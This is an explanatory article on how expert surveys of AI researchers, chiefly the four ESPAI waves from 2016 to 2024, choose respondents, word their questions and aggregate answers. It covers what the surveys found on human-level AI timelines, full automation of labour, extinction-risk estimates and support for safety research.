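# How AI expert opinion, and the group counted as AI experts, have changed since 2016

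## Who is counted as an AI expert, and how are they asked?

Expert surveys on artificial intelligence (AI) gather the judgments of people who work on AI, or study it closely, about when machines will reach particular abilities and what that will mean for humanity. Researchers ran at least nine of them between 2009 and 2019, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). Most of those teams surveyed experts only once. The main exception is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research project under Katja Grace, ran in four waves, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly identical questions. The paper on the first wave was the sixteenth most discussed in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, and writers at the New York Times, the Economist and Vox cited the second wave.

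In 2016, the respondents' combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outdoing humans at every task by 2061. By the end of 2024, the forecast year was 2042, according to Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian financial news site. AI Impacts wrote to about 1,600 researchers in 2016 and to nearly 20,000 in 2024, and the share who answered fell from 21% to 10%. Because the two forecasts come from rather different groups, nobody can tell from the dates alone how much of the nineteen-year difference is a change of mind.

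### Picking the experts

No licence or exam defines an AI expert, so every survey team has to choose a rule. For ESPAI, AI Impacts collects the names of people who published in certain leading AI conferences and journals in the year before the survey, looks for their email addresses and writes to them. The list of people invited to a survey is called its sampling frame. AI Impacts can build this one without judging who is wise or eminent, and another team could rebuild it from the proceedings. Because one paper is enough to qualify, the frame includes many people early in their careers, and in 2023 the median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years. The frame also changes with each survey, so someone who published in 2021 but not in 2022 was eligible for the 2022 wave but not the 2023 one.

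The rule also leaves people out. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the paper on the 2016 survey, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) acknowledged that their two conferences represented machine learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from data), not AI as a whole. They were somewhat reassured that Toby Walsh, who asked a broader set of AI and robotics experts an almost identical question in 2017, got dates within a few years of theirs. A newer gap may matter more, because it affects the researchers who see new systems first. The companies that build the most advanced systems publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names. According to Portfolio, the survey team therefore thinks that researchers at those companies are probably underrepresented in the 2024 sample.

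Publishing on machine learning is evidence that someone knows the field, but not that they are good at forecasting, as AI Impacts acknowledges. It is also little evidence that they understand economics or politics, which affect how a technology spreads. People who have built a career on AI may rate its prospects higher than others would. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists this kind of selection among the known weaknesses of expert surveys.

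Before 2016, researchers usually decided for themselves which groups of experts to poll. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a poll from 2012 and 2013 for which they chose the groups. They wanted to learn what probability the best experts gave to high-level machine intelligence, so they had to decide who the best experts were. The median estimate of when it would have a 50% chance of existing fell between 2040 and 2050. That estimate isn't directly comparable with the ESPAI results, because the poll required only a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Grace and colleagues started from that wording in 2016 and made it stricter, and they note that the looser definition should, other things equal, produce earlier dates.

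Some teams compile a list of AI researchers using their own criteria. O'Donovan and colleagues did this for a 2025 survey with about 4,000 respondents, more than any ESPAI wave has had. Such a list can cover more than six venues, but it depends on what its compilers count as AI research. A larger sample doesn't make the results interchangeable with ESPAI's. Portfolio compared a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers with the 2024 wave and noted that the samples and methods differ, so a low figure for concern about extinction in the first doesn't refute a higher figure in the second.

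A standing panel recruits people once and surveys them repeatedly. The largest in this field is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy et al., 2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and technologists, with members of the public surveyed for comparison. The institute also surveys superforecasters, people with a record of unusual accuracy in forecasting contests. LEAP's definition of "expert" is much broader than "author of a machine-learning paper", and the choice of group affects the forecasts. In spring 2026 the panel forecast when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update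 Their AI Timelines* (2026).

Some organisers deliberately let panel members influence one another. In late 2025, two groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries, including policy advisers and governance specialists as well as AI researchers. Each expert rated a set of risks anonymously, saw the others' reasoning and could then revise their ratings (IDM, 2026, *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*). The last round produces a considered group judgment, whereas a mailed questionnaire aims to collect independent opinions, so a gap between a Delphi result and an ESPAI result may come from the procedure alone.

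### The four ESPAI waves

ESPAI is the only one of these surveys with comparable data from both ends of the period since 2016. In 2016 and 2022 it drew its sample from the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, in 2016 still NIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In 2023 AI Impacts added three more conferences, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the Journal of Machine Learning Research (JMLR), and it kept all six venues for 2024. The 2016 figures below come from Grace and colleagues, the 2022 figures from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the 2023 figures from the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), and the 2024 figures from Portfolio.

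| Wave | Fieldwork | Venues | Publication year | Invitations | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | May–June 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | 2015 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | June–August 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML (random half of the authors) | 2021 | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | October 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | 2022 | 18,459 working addresses | 2,778 | 15% |
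| 2024 | December 2024 | the same six | 2023 | 19,874 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% |

The response rate is the share of invited people who answer, but the four figures in the last column don't measure quite the same thing. For 2023, the team sent 20,066 emails, of which 1,607 bounced, and divided the number of responses by the number of emails that didn't bounce. Dividing by all the emails sent would give just under 14%. For 2024, AI Impacts later found that it had invited some people by mistake and dropped their 472 responses, nearly a quarter of the 2,052 it had received. The true rate also depends on how many of the other invitations were mistakes, which can't be determined from the published 10%. The 2022 and 2023 figures include partial responses, though 95% of the 2023 responses were complete.

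Even so, the response rate fell from wave to wave. Low rates are normal for surveys sent to many people. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys with a median rate of 26%, and about 10% for surveys that went to more than 20,000 people. In 2023 the team first tried the survey on two small groups, offering one $50 and the other nothing. The paid group's response rate was substantially higher, so the team then paid everyone. The team also kept the invitation vague about the topic so that people with strong views on AI risk would not be more likely to respond. This was meant to reduce non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer hold different views from those who do not.

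Each result is based on fewer people than the totals in the table suggest, because AI Impacts gives each person a random selection of the questions to keep the questionnaire short. In 2023, 1,714 people gave usable forecasts of human-level machine intelligence, but only 774 answered the companion question about jobs. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, but only 149 answered the general question about human extinction, and 162 answered a version about people's inability to control AI.

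### The questions

The ESPAI surveys repeatedly use two definitions. The first is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore tasks that inherently require a human, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, not what firms would adopt. They are also told to assume that science continues without a major disruption, so their answers are conditional and should leave out any war or long halt to research that they expect.

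The other is full automation of labor (FAOL). An occupation is fully automatable once machines could do it better and more cheaply than people, and FAOL arrives when this is true of every occupation. Respondents who get this question start by estimating dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name a job they expect to be among the last to be automated, and finally date FAOL itself. This block does not include the instruction about undisrupted science. In every wave, respondents have put FAOL more than half a century later than HLMI, although the two definitions seem to describe nearly the same event. The researchers who run the survey say they do not know why.

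For both, AI Impacts uses two framings. Half of the respondents get the fixed-probabilities framing, which asks in how many years the chance will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half get the fixed-years framing, which asks for the chance that the event will have happened within, for example, 10, 20 and 50 years. (For HLMI in 2023 the last figure was 40, an error from an earlier wave that the team kept for consistency.) Each person gets the same framing throughout. The two framings are logically equivalent, but the fixed-years framing produces later dates.

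Since 2016 AI Impacts has asked respondents to suppose that HLMI exists and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). In 2022 it first asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A second version of this question narrows the cause to people's inability to control advanced AI, and a third, new in 2023, adds a 100-year limit. Each respondent sees at most one of the three versions. None of them has a 2016 value, so any claim that the answer has risen or fallen since 2016 has to rest on the five-outcome question.

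### From three answers to one year

Each survey wave's headline date, such as 2047 for the 2023 wave, is the result of a calculation, not a typical respondent's answer. The calculation has changed little since 2016.

Whatever the framing, each respondent gives three pairs of a number of years and a probability. To get a forecast for every year, the analysts fit the cumulative curve of a gamma distribution to these three points. The curve starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%, usually with a long tail to the right. Its form depends on two numbers, a shape *k* and a scale *θ* in years. The probability that the event falls in a given future year *t* is proportional to t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ), and the cumulative curve adds up those probabilities. The analysts use a computer to find the *k* and *θ* that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three stated probabilities.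 Because there are three points and only two numbers to adjust, the curve usually comes close to the answers without matching them exactly.

Take three invented respondents.

Ada is given the fixed-probabilities framing and answers 10% in 5 years, 50% in 15 and 90% in 35. Her best-fitting curve has a shape of about 2 and a scale of about 9 years. With a shape of 2, the cumulative probability after t years is 1 − (1 + t/9) · e^(−t/9), which gives 49.6% at 15 years, close to the 50% she stated.

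Ben is asked the question in the fixed-years framing, and he gives a 20% chance within 10 years, 35% within 20 and 60% within 40. These answers are close to a curve with shape 1 and scale 45, or 1 − e^(−t/45). Ben never stated a year for an even chance, but the curve reaches 50% at about 31 years.

Cleo, who is given fixed probabilities and asked for years, gives this a 10% chance of happening within 30 years, 50% within 100 and 90% within 230. The curve fitted to her answers has a shape parameter of about 2 and a scale parameter of about 60.

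The next step is to average the three curves, year by year. The analysts do not average the dates. For each future year they take the mean of everyone's probability, and the result is a new curve, the aggregate forecast. With the rounded values above it looks like this:

| Years from now | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 20% | 1% | 17% |
| 20 | 65% | 36% | 4% | 35% |
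| 33 | 88% | 52% | 11% | 50% |
| 60 | 99% | 74% | 26% | 66% |
| 100 | 100% | 89% | 50% | 80% |

The average crosses 50% at about 33 years. If the three had answered in 2023, the group's 50% year would be 2056, meaning the combined forecast gives the event an even chance of happening by then.

The early part of the average mostly reflects the forecasts of people with short timelines. The average reaches 10% after roughly six and a half years, when Ada's own curve is already at 16% and Cleo's is still below 1%. An aggregate can therefore show a real chance of HLMI within a few years while most of the group thinks that very unlikely. The average reaches 50% at 33 years, but the median of the three personal 50% years is Ben's 31, and their mean is about 49 because Cleo's is 100. Nothing in the three forecasts makes 33 the correct answer. Tom Adamczewski has since reworked the 2023 data and released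 open-source code, introduced in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, so that anyone can try other methods on the real answers.

How to weight the two framings is a similar choice. AI Impacts weights them equally, reasoning that no one knows which produces better forecasts. Because half the sample gets each framing, this also weights every respondent equally.

Cleaning the data also involves judgment. In the 2023 survey, some people entered a calendar year instead of a number of years, and the team subtracted 2023. Another 196 gave cumulative probabilities that fell over time, which is impossible, and the team deleted those answers. The team recorded "never" as 100 million years. These changes seem sensible and have a small effect. AI Impacts first gave 2059 as the 50% year for HLMI in the 2022 wave, but the preprint on the 2023 wave gives 2060 for the same answers because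 the code and cleaning had changed slightly. Both figures are still in use.

The band around the aggregate curve in published charts shows how far the average might shift if other people were drawn from the same pool. Readers easily mistake it for the range of expert opinion. Analysts produce the band by bootstrapping, which means drawing respondents at random from the sample, with repeats, and recomputing the average thousands of times. The band narrowed in 2023 because the sample had grown, and Grace and colleagues warn that the respondents had not moved closer together.

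### What can change between two waves

If a later wave gives an earlier 50% year than a previous one, and the analysts ran the same code on both waves, four things could explain the change. The three invented respondents are enough to show how.

The organisers may have invited different people. If the new list of venues leaves out Cleo's subfield, the average of Ada's and Ben's forecasts crosses 50% after just under 20 years instead of 33, even though neither has changed their mind. This is a composition effect, in which the group's answer changes because its membership does. ESPAI went from two venues to six between 2022 and 2023, and even a fixed list brings in new authors every year, in a field that has grown quickly.

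Different people may also have replied. If someone who answered one survey ignores the invitation to the next, the effect on the result is the same as if she had not been invited. A constant response bias is fairly harmless for the trend. If sceptics had always been half as likely to answer as enthusiasts, the forecasts in every wave would be too early by a similar amount, and the change between waves would still be informative. A shift in the bias would distort the trend, and the bias could have shifted because the response rate has halved in eight years.

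AI Impacts has kept the wording of its surveys very stable. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all the questions as identical to those of 2016 and 2022, with small edits to some task descriptions and a few new items. Comparisons with other surveys are much less reliable. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 296 researchers from the same two conferences in 2019, midway between the first two ESPAI waves, but it changed the definition of HLMI and many other questions. AI Impacts regards much of that survey's data as not directly comparable with its own.

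Individual experts may also have changed their minds, which is what most readers take a headline about "shifting expert opinion" to mean. Surveys that draw a fresh sample each time cannot show this directly. That requires asking the same people again, as LEAP does by design. AI Impacts tried it once, in 2022, when it wrote again to everyone who had completed the 2016 survey or the one by Zhang and colleagues and gave them the questions they had answered before. But panel members drop out, and those who stay for years may come to differ from those who leave.

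## What have the experts said since 2016?

AI Impacts collected the answers for the fourth ESPAI wave in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The answers cannot reflect anything that happened in the twenty-one months before publication. The 2024 figures in the table come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). A dash marks a missing figure.

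| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 50% year | 2061 | 2060 (first published as 2059) | 2047 | 2042 |
| Years from survey to that date | 45 | 38 | 24 | 18 |
| FAOL, 50% year | about 2136 | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |
| Years from survey to that date | about 120 | 142 | 93 | 74 |
| "Extremely bad" outcome of HLMI, median | 5% | 5% | 5% | – |
| The same, mean | – | 14% | 9% | – |
| The same, share giving at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% | – |
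| Extinction or disempowerment (general question), median | not asked | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| The same, mean | not asked | – | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Share wanting more AI safety research | 47% | 69% | 70% | 72% |
| Share wanting much slower AI progress | – | – | 5% | 9% |

### The dates

In 2016 the combined forecast gave HLMI an even chance of existing by 2061. The date had hardly changed by 2022, when it was 2059 or 2060, depending on which of the two published figures is used. It then moved to 2047 in the 2023 forecast and 2042 in the 2024 forecast.

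In 2016, respondents expected HLMI by 2061, which was 45 years away. In December 2024, they expected it by 2042, which was 18 years away. The wait shortened by 27 years, of which eight had passed between the surveys and 19 came from respondents naming an earlier date.

Eighteen of the nineteen years of change came between the summer of 2022 and December 2024. The forecast date moved thirteen years earlier in the roughly fifteen months between the second and third waves, and another five years earlier in the fourteen months between the third and fourth, which is less than half the speed. (Portfolio starts from 2059, so its larger jump is twelve years, still the largest.) Some of the thirteen years may be due to a change in who was surveyed, since venues were added in 2023.

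In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also reported a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, though this figure mostly reflects the respondents with the shortest timelines.

In the paper on the first wave, Grace and colleagues reported a 50% chance of FAOL within about 120 years, by the mid-2130s. By 2022 that date had moved almost thirty years later, to 2164, while the date for HLMI had not changed. The question about jobs alone would have suggested that AI researchers had become much more conservative in their forecasts between 2016 and 2022. The FAOL date then moved 48 years earlier in one wave and another 18 years earlier in the next.

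There are reasons to put less weight on individual FAOL dates. Fewer people answer the FAOL question than the HLMI one. Half of the respondents get the fixed-years framing, in which AI Impacts asks about horizons of at most 50 years, so for them a date in the 2160s comes from the tail of the fitted gamma curve. The choice of summary also matters more for such distant dates. In 2016, the median individual answers were 50 years for a 10% chance of FAOL, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance. The pooled forecast put the 50% chance about 20 years later than the median individual did.

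Respondents give much later dates for FAOL than for HLMI, largely because of how the questions are worded, but the two forecasts have shortened by nearly the same proportion. Between 2022 and 2023, the remaining time to HLMI fell from 38 years to 24, a cut of 37%, and the remaining time to FAOL fell from 142 years to 93, a cut of 35%. Between 2023 and 2024, the cuts were 25% for HLMI and 20% for FAOL. These similar cuts make it less likely that the HLMI result is an accident of one question. They don't rule out a change in who answered as the cause, since the same new venues supplied respondents for both questions.

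The gap between the two dates has also narrowed, from 104 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. According to Portfolio, the survey team suspects that differences in the definitions and in how the questions were asked may explain part of it.

### The risk of catastrophe

The longest record on risk comes from the question on five long-run outcomes of HLMI. In 2016 the median probabilities were 20% for extremely good, 25% for good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 5% for extremely bad. They add up to 80% rather than 100% because each median was calculated separately.

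The median for "extremely bad" was again 5% in both 2022 and 2023, but the mean fell from 14% to 9% between those surveys. *Thousand Authors*, a set of slides on the 2023 paper from the Rose-Hulman Institute of Technology, highlights this drop. The share of respondents who gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance also fell, from 48% in 2022 to 38% in the 2023 paper, as quoted by IFLScience, a popular-science site.

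A median can miss a change of this size, as an invented example shows. Suppose ten people give the worst outcome probabilities of 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 60%. The median is 5%, the mean is 12.3%, and four of the ten are at 10% or more. Now replace the person at 60% with someone at 10%, and one of the people at 10% with someone at 5%. The median is still 5%, but the mean has dropped to 6.8% and only three people are at 10% or more. A few very worried people have a large effect on the mean and almost none on the median, so news reports that confuse the two are badly wrong. IFLScience called the 2023 survey's 5% median a mean. The mean for the general extinction-or-disempowerment question was 16.2%, from 1,321 answers, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

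Unlike the five-outcome question, the general one does not tell respondents to suppose that HLMI exists. Its median was 5% in both 2022 and 2023. In 2023, everyone who finished the questionnaire was asked the five-outcome question and one of the three versions of the general one. AI Impacts points out that three of these four questions had a median of 5%, while the fourth had 10%. The share of people giving at least 10% was 38% for the five-outcome question and between 41% and 51% for the other three.

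In 2024 the median for the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. The mean is the better guide to how much the group as a whole moved. People who estimate probabilities of this kind mostly choose round numbers, and few choose one between 5% and 10%, so the median tends to jump from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of respondents say 10% or more. In 2023 that share was already at least 41%, the lowest for any version of the question, and it was below half because the median was 5%. It therefore had to rise by at most nine or ten percentage points, and possibly only a few, for the median to double.

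Portfolio also reports the pooled 2024 result for all three versions of the question. The 1,489 answers had a mean of 18.2%, with 51% of respondents giving at least 10% and 26% giving at least 25%. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a report on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, gives a mean of 18% and a median of 10% for the same 1,489 answers. That count covers all three versions, so fewer people answered the general question, and its 10% figure comes from a smaller sample than the round's total number of respondents suggests.

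Individual answers vary widely around these figures. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania gives the quartiles from a December 2024 survey that he does not name but whose figures match the 2024 wave. A quarter of the respondents put the probability at 1% or less, half at 10% or less, and a quarter at 25% or more, with some as high as 100%. He concludes that "the field can't agree on anything", so outsiders have no consensus to rely on. This goes a little too far, because three-quarters of the respondents gave about 1% or more, which is high for an outcome as bad as extinction. But he is right that the 10% median hides how much they disagree.

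AI Impacts summarises the answers by saying that high hopes and dire concerns usually come together. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Of the respondents who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

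The organisers of a public event at Harvard University put an adapted version of the general question to their audience. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%, three times the mean among AI researchers surveyed in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* offers several explanations: the audience had chosen to attend, the question included the extra word "unimpeded", people picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and more than two years had passed between the surveys. Any of these could produce a large gap, and there is no way to tell how much each contributed.

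The interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published in 2026 have the same weakness. They feature twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at the first two, puts the chance of human extinction at about a half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, which he calls absurdly high. These companies' researchers are probably underrepresented in ESPAI, so it would be useful to know whether they are more worried than the authors who do answer, but the interviews can't show that. According to SMARTmania, Palisade Research found its subjects through its own contacts, members of safety teams are overrepresented among them, and the people who agreed to talk were mostly those with something to say. Nanda's figure matters mainly because it matches the median answer in ESPAI, which was not given on camera and covered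 a slightly broader outcome.

### Dates and risk moved at different times

Contrary to the common account, researchers did not consistently grow more worried as they came to expect powerful AI sooner. The forecast date for HLMI moved forward the most between 2022 and 2023, by thirteen years. In the same period, the median for extinction or disempowerment stayed at 5%. On the five-outcome question, the mean fell and fewer respondents answered 10% or above, so on that measure they became less worried. The general question's median rose a year later, when the HLMI date moved by only five years.

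The fall appears in the five-outcome question, while the rise appears in the general extinction-or-disempowerment question. Neither Portfolio nor SMARTmania gives a 2024 figure for the five outcomes. If the five-outcome mean also rose in 2024, the two questions would show a similar dip and recovery. If it did not, the rise would look more like an effect of one question's wording. The claim that experts have grown more worried since 2016 also has no direct support, because the five-outcome question had the same median in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

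The earlier date for HLMI and the unchanged 5% in the 2023 results are compatible. Respondents answer the five-outcome question on the assumption that HLMI has arrived, so someone who moves HLMI from 2060 to 2047 has a reason to change the 5% only if an earlier arrival is itself more dangerous. Many people think it is. Portfolio makes the argument in passing, noting that the date determines how much time society, regulators and developers have to solve the safety problems. But a researcher who thinks the danger depends on how machines are built and who controls them, and hardly at all on the year, could expect HLMI sooner without changing their estimate of the risk.

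In the version with a 100-year limit, by contrast, an earlier HLMI date should automatically raise the answer, at least for people who used to expect HLMI near the end of that period or later, because more of the danger now falls within it. The effect would be small for most respondents, since the even-chance date was already well within 100 years in every wave.

A change in who was surveyed might also explain the pattern. If authors from the four venues added in 2023 expected HLMI sooner than NeurIPS and ICML authors but worried less about it, the combined results would show the same pattern even if no individual had changed their mind. The headline figures don't show whether this happened.

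### What worries respondents most

AI Impacts also asks how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. In 2024 the top concerns were about information. 83% of respondents thought that AI making it easy to spread false information, for instance through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% thought the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69% and 72% thought so of dangerous groups getting hold of powerful tools such as engineered viruses, authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and growing inequality. The share was 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals and 43% for an AI causing a catastrophe.

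These percentages help to explain why only 3% of respondents named existential risk as their main concern in the survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers that Portfolio sets beside the 2024 wave. Respondents to that survey could write whatever they liked. Someone can give extinction or disempowerment a 10% chance and still think misinformation is more pressing. People answer an open question about their main worry with what is at the front of their mind, so concern about extinction looks rarer than when a question names extinction and asks for a number.

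The 2023 wave had a similar range. For each of the eleven named scenarios, and for "other", at least a third of participants said substantial or extreme concern was warranted.

### Answers that hardly moved

Opinion on the intelligence explosion has changed more slowly than the forecast dates. This is the argument that once AI systems do most of the research that improves AI, each advance could speed up the next, making progress many times faster within a few years. AI Impacts has asked about it since 2016. That year, 29% of respondents thought the argument was likely to be broadly correct, including 12% who put the probability above 80%. Another 21% thought the chances were about even, and 50% thought it unlikely, including 26% who thought it quite unlikely. Grace and colleagues found much the same spread in 2022 and 2023.

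That stability is a little odd, because the date for HLMI moved by thirteen years in one wave. One might expect people who now think machines will soon do every task to think harder about what happens when those tasks include AI research. Part of the explanation is that respondents seem to have expected acceleration all along, but not a sudden one. The median respondent in 2016 gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty. Many had also seen some acceleration already. In their own area, 65% said progress had been faster in the second half of their career than in the first, while 11% said the opposite.

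Support for more safety research has also been steady, apart from a rise between 2016 and 2022. In 2016, 47% of respondents wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority than it had at the time. The figure was 69% in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024, and the differences between the last three are too small to treat as a trend.

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which draws on the same 2019 survey as *Forecasting AI Progress*, found that 68% of machine-learning researchers wanted AI safety prioritised more than it was, and compares this with 47% in 2016. If the comparison is sound, support for safety research grew between 2016 and 2019, while forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) did not change, and it had stopped growing three years before those forecasts shortened.

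The comparison is imperfect because the 2019 survey defined AI safety broadly, as work on "making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy" and better at following the operator's intentions. A definition that includes plain reliability will appeal to people who have no particular fear of catastrophe. But the 2022 wave of ESPAI got almost the same result, 69%, using the 2016 questions, so the wording is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

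Both surveys asked about priority relative to the present, so it is not entirely clear what a constant 70% means. If the amount of safety research grew between 2022 and 2024, respondents who said "more" in 2024 wanted an increase from a higher level, and the amount they wanted could have risen even though the percentage did not. Some respondents may also say "more" out of habit to almost any question about safety. The survey results can't separate these two effects.

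### How fast respondents want AI to go

AI experts agree more about safety research than about how fast AI should progress. In 2024, AI Impacts asked respondents which global pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about the future. 34% chose a faster pace than the current one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current pace. Grace and colleagues found a similar division in 2023, with no majority for any option.

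The only visible change is that the share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. That 9% is roughly a quarter of the third who want a slower pace, and the rest want a milder slowdown.

Support for safety research and support for slowing down are separate opinions. Since 72% wanted more safety research and 34% wanted slower progress, at least 38% of respondents must have wanted the research without the slowdown. (This treats the two percentages as if they came from the same people, which is only approximately true when each respondent gets a random selection of questions.) The respondents gave these answers well before September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, publicly called for slower development and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him. No ESPAI wave has yet measured whether AI researchers at large have moved in the same direction since then.

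## How much depends on the wording of the questions?

AI Impacts randomly assigns ESPAI respondents different wordings of the same question, so any difference between the groups that is too big to be luck comes from the wording. Some of these differences are larger than the changes over time that newspapers report. The biggest change between two waves brought the forecast year for a 50% chance of HLMI thirteen years closer, while in 2023 the two framings of the HLMI question gave answers seventeen years apart.

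### Tasks or occupations

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is the largest of all, at 69 years in 2023 and 56 in 2024. In principle, there should be almost no gap. Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too. FAOL could even come first, since some tasks belong to no occupation. Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and offer several possible explanations without choosing between them.

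One possible explanation is that only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without a major setback, so someone who expects a war or a collapse might give a later date for FAOL. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) sets out the raw answers to the 2023 survey in full, and they make it hard to believe that this is the main cause. Among people who got the fixed-years framing, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years was 50%, and the median chance of FAOL within 50 years was 10%. If the two events are the same and only the risk of disruption separates the answers, respondents would have to see at least an 80% chance of something that halts AI research for decades.

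The order of the questions may matter more. The job questions that come before FAOL make respondents think about hard cases, while the HLMI question lets them picture "every task" however they like. Of the jobs that respondents in 2023 expected to be among the last to be automated, 91 were in computing and mathematics, 77 in the sciences, 56 in healthcare, 49 in management and 39 in the arts, sport and media. Many AI researchers seem to have thought of jobs similar to their own.

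Those answers count somewhat against another suggestion, that people think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". If physical work were what delayed FAOL, plumbers and electricians would probably be near the top of the list, but the five largest groups are mostly desk jobs and professions.

Respondents may also take FAOL as a forecast of what employers will do, although the question tells them to think of feasibility and not adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which language models drafted and RAND researchers checked, makes this mistake when it states that FAOL "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". If people reviewing the literature missed this mistake, some respondents with a minute to spend on the question have probably made it too.

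Few readers see the later date. Adamczewski checked twenty articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. Seven articles is a small sample, but the pattern fits the press coverage, in which the 2047 date for human-level AI is far more familiar than the 2116 date for full automation.

### Years or probabilities

The other large effect comes from whether the questions ask for years or probabilities. The table gives the median answers in 2023, before any curve-fitting.

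| | Fixed probabilities: years until the chance is 10%, 50%, 90% | Fixed years: chance within 10, 20 and 40 years (for FAOL 10, 20 and 50) |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20, 50 | 10%, 30%, 50% |
| FAOL | 40, 70, 100 | 0%, 2%, 10% |

People asked for the probability of HLMI within fixed numbers of years gave 10% at 10 years and 50% at 40 years. People asked when HLMI would reach fixed probabilities gave 5 and 20 years, half as long at both points where the two groups can be compared. The ratio is the same after fitting and averaging, with the 50% point 34 years away in the fixed-years group and 17 in the other. The headline year of 2047 therefore combines a forecast of roughly 2057 from one group with a forecast of roughly 2040 from the other.

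The effect also appears in forecasts about ordinary jobs. The median respondent in the fixed-years group gave a 50% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, only about one person in seven put the 50% point in 2043 or later.

Another team, Zhang and colleagues, found the same effect in the 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress*, which also split its respondents between the framings. Those who got fixed probabilities gave timelines 57% shorter. In a statistical model that included both the framing and the respondents' backgrounds, only the framing significantly predicted the length of the timeline.

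AI Impacts deals with the difference by weighting the two framings equally. Adamczewski notes in a footnote that purists might instead call expert opinion on the date "undefined or unstable", since it changes with details that shouldn't matter. They would be partly right, because most researchers probably have no date in mind until somebody asks, and then work one out from whatever the question supplies, including its horizons or percentages. But the answers aren't arbitrary. Under both framings, respondents put HLMI decades before FAOL, and the average guess of a large group with some knowledge can still be informative. Adamczewski concludes that the framings have to be combined for the survey to be useful, and that the separate results should be available too.

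### Asking about catastrophe

Answers to the five-outcome question didn't show what people had in mind when they put 5% on "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2022 AI Impacts added the extinction-or-disempowerment question to find out, and asked it in more than one version to see how much the wording changed the answers. AI Impacts explains that it included "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to cover futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people survive.

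| Question | 2022: mean, median (answers) | 2023: mean, median (answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 15.7%, 5% (149) | 16.2%, 5% (1,321) |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 20.5%, 10% (162) | 19.4%, 10% (661) |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | not asked | 14.4%, 5% (655) |
| Five-outcome question, "extremely bad" | 14%, 5% (559) | 9%, 5% (2,704) |

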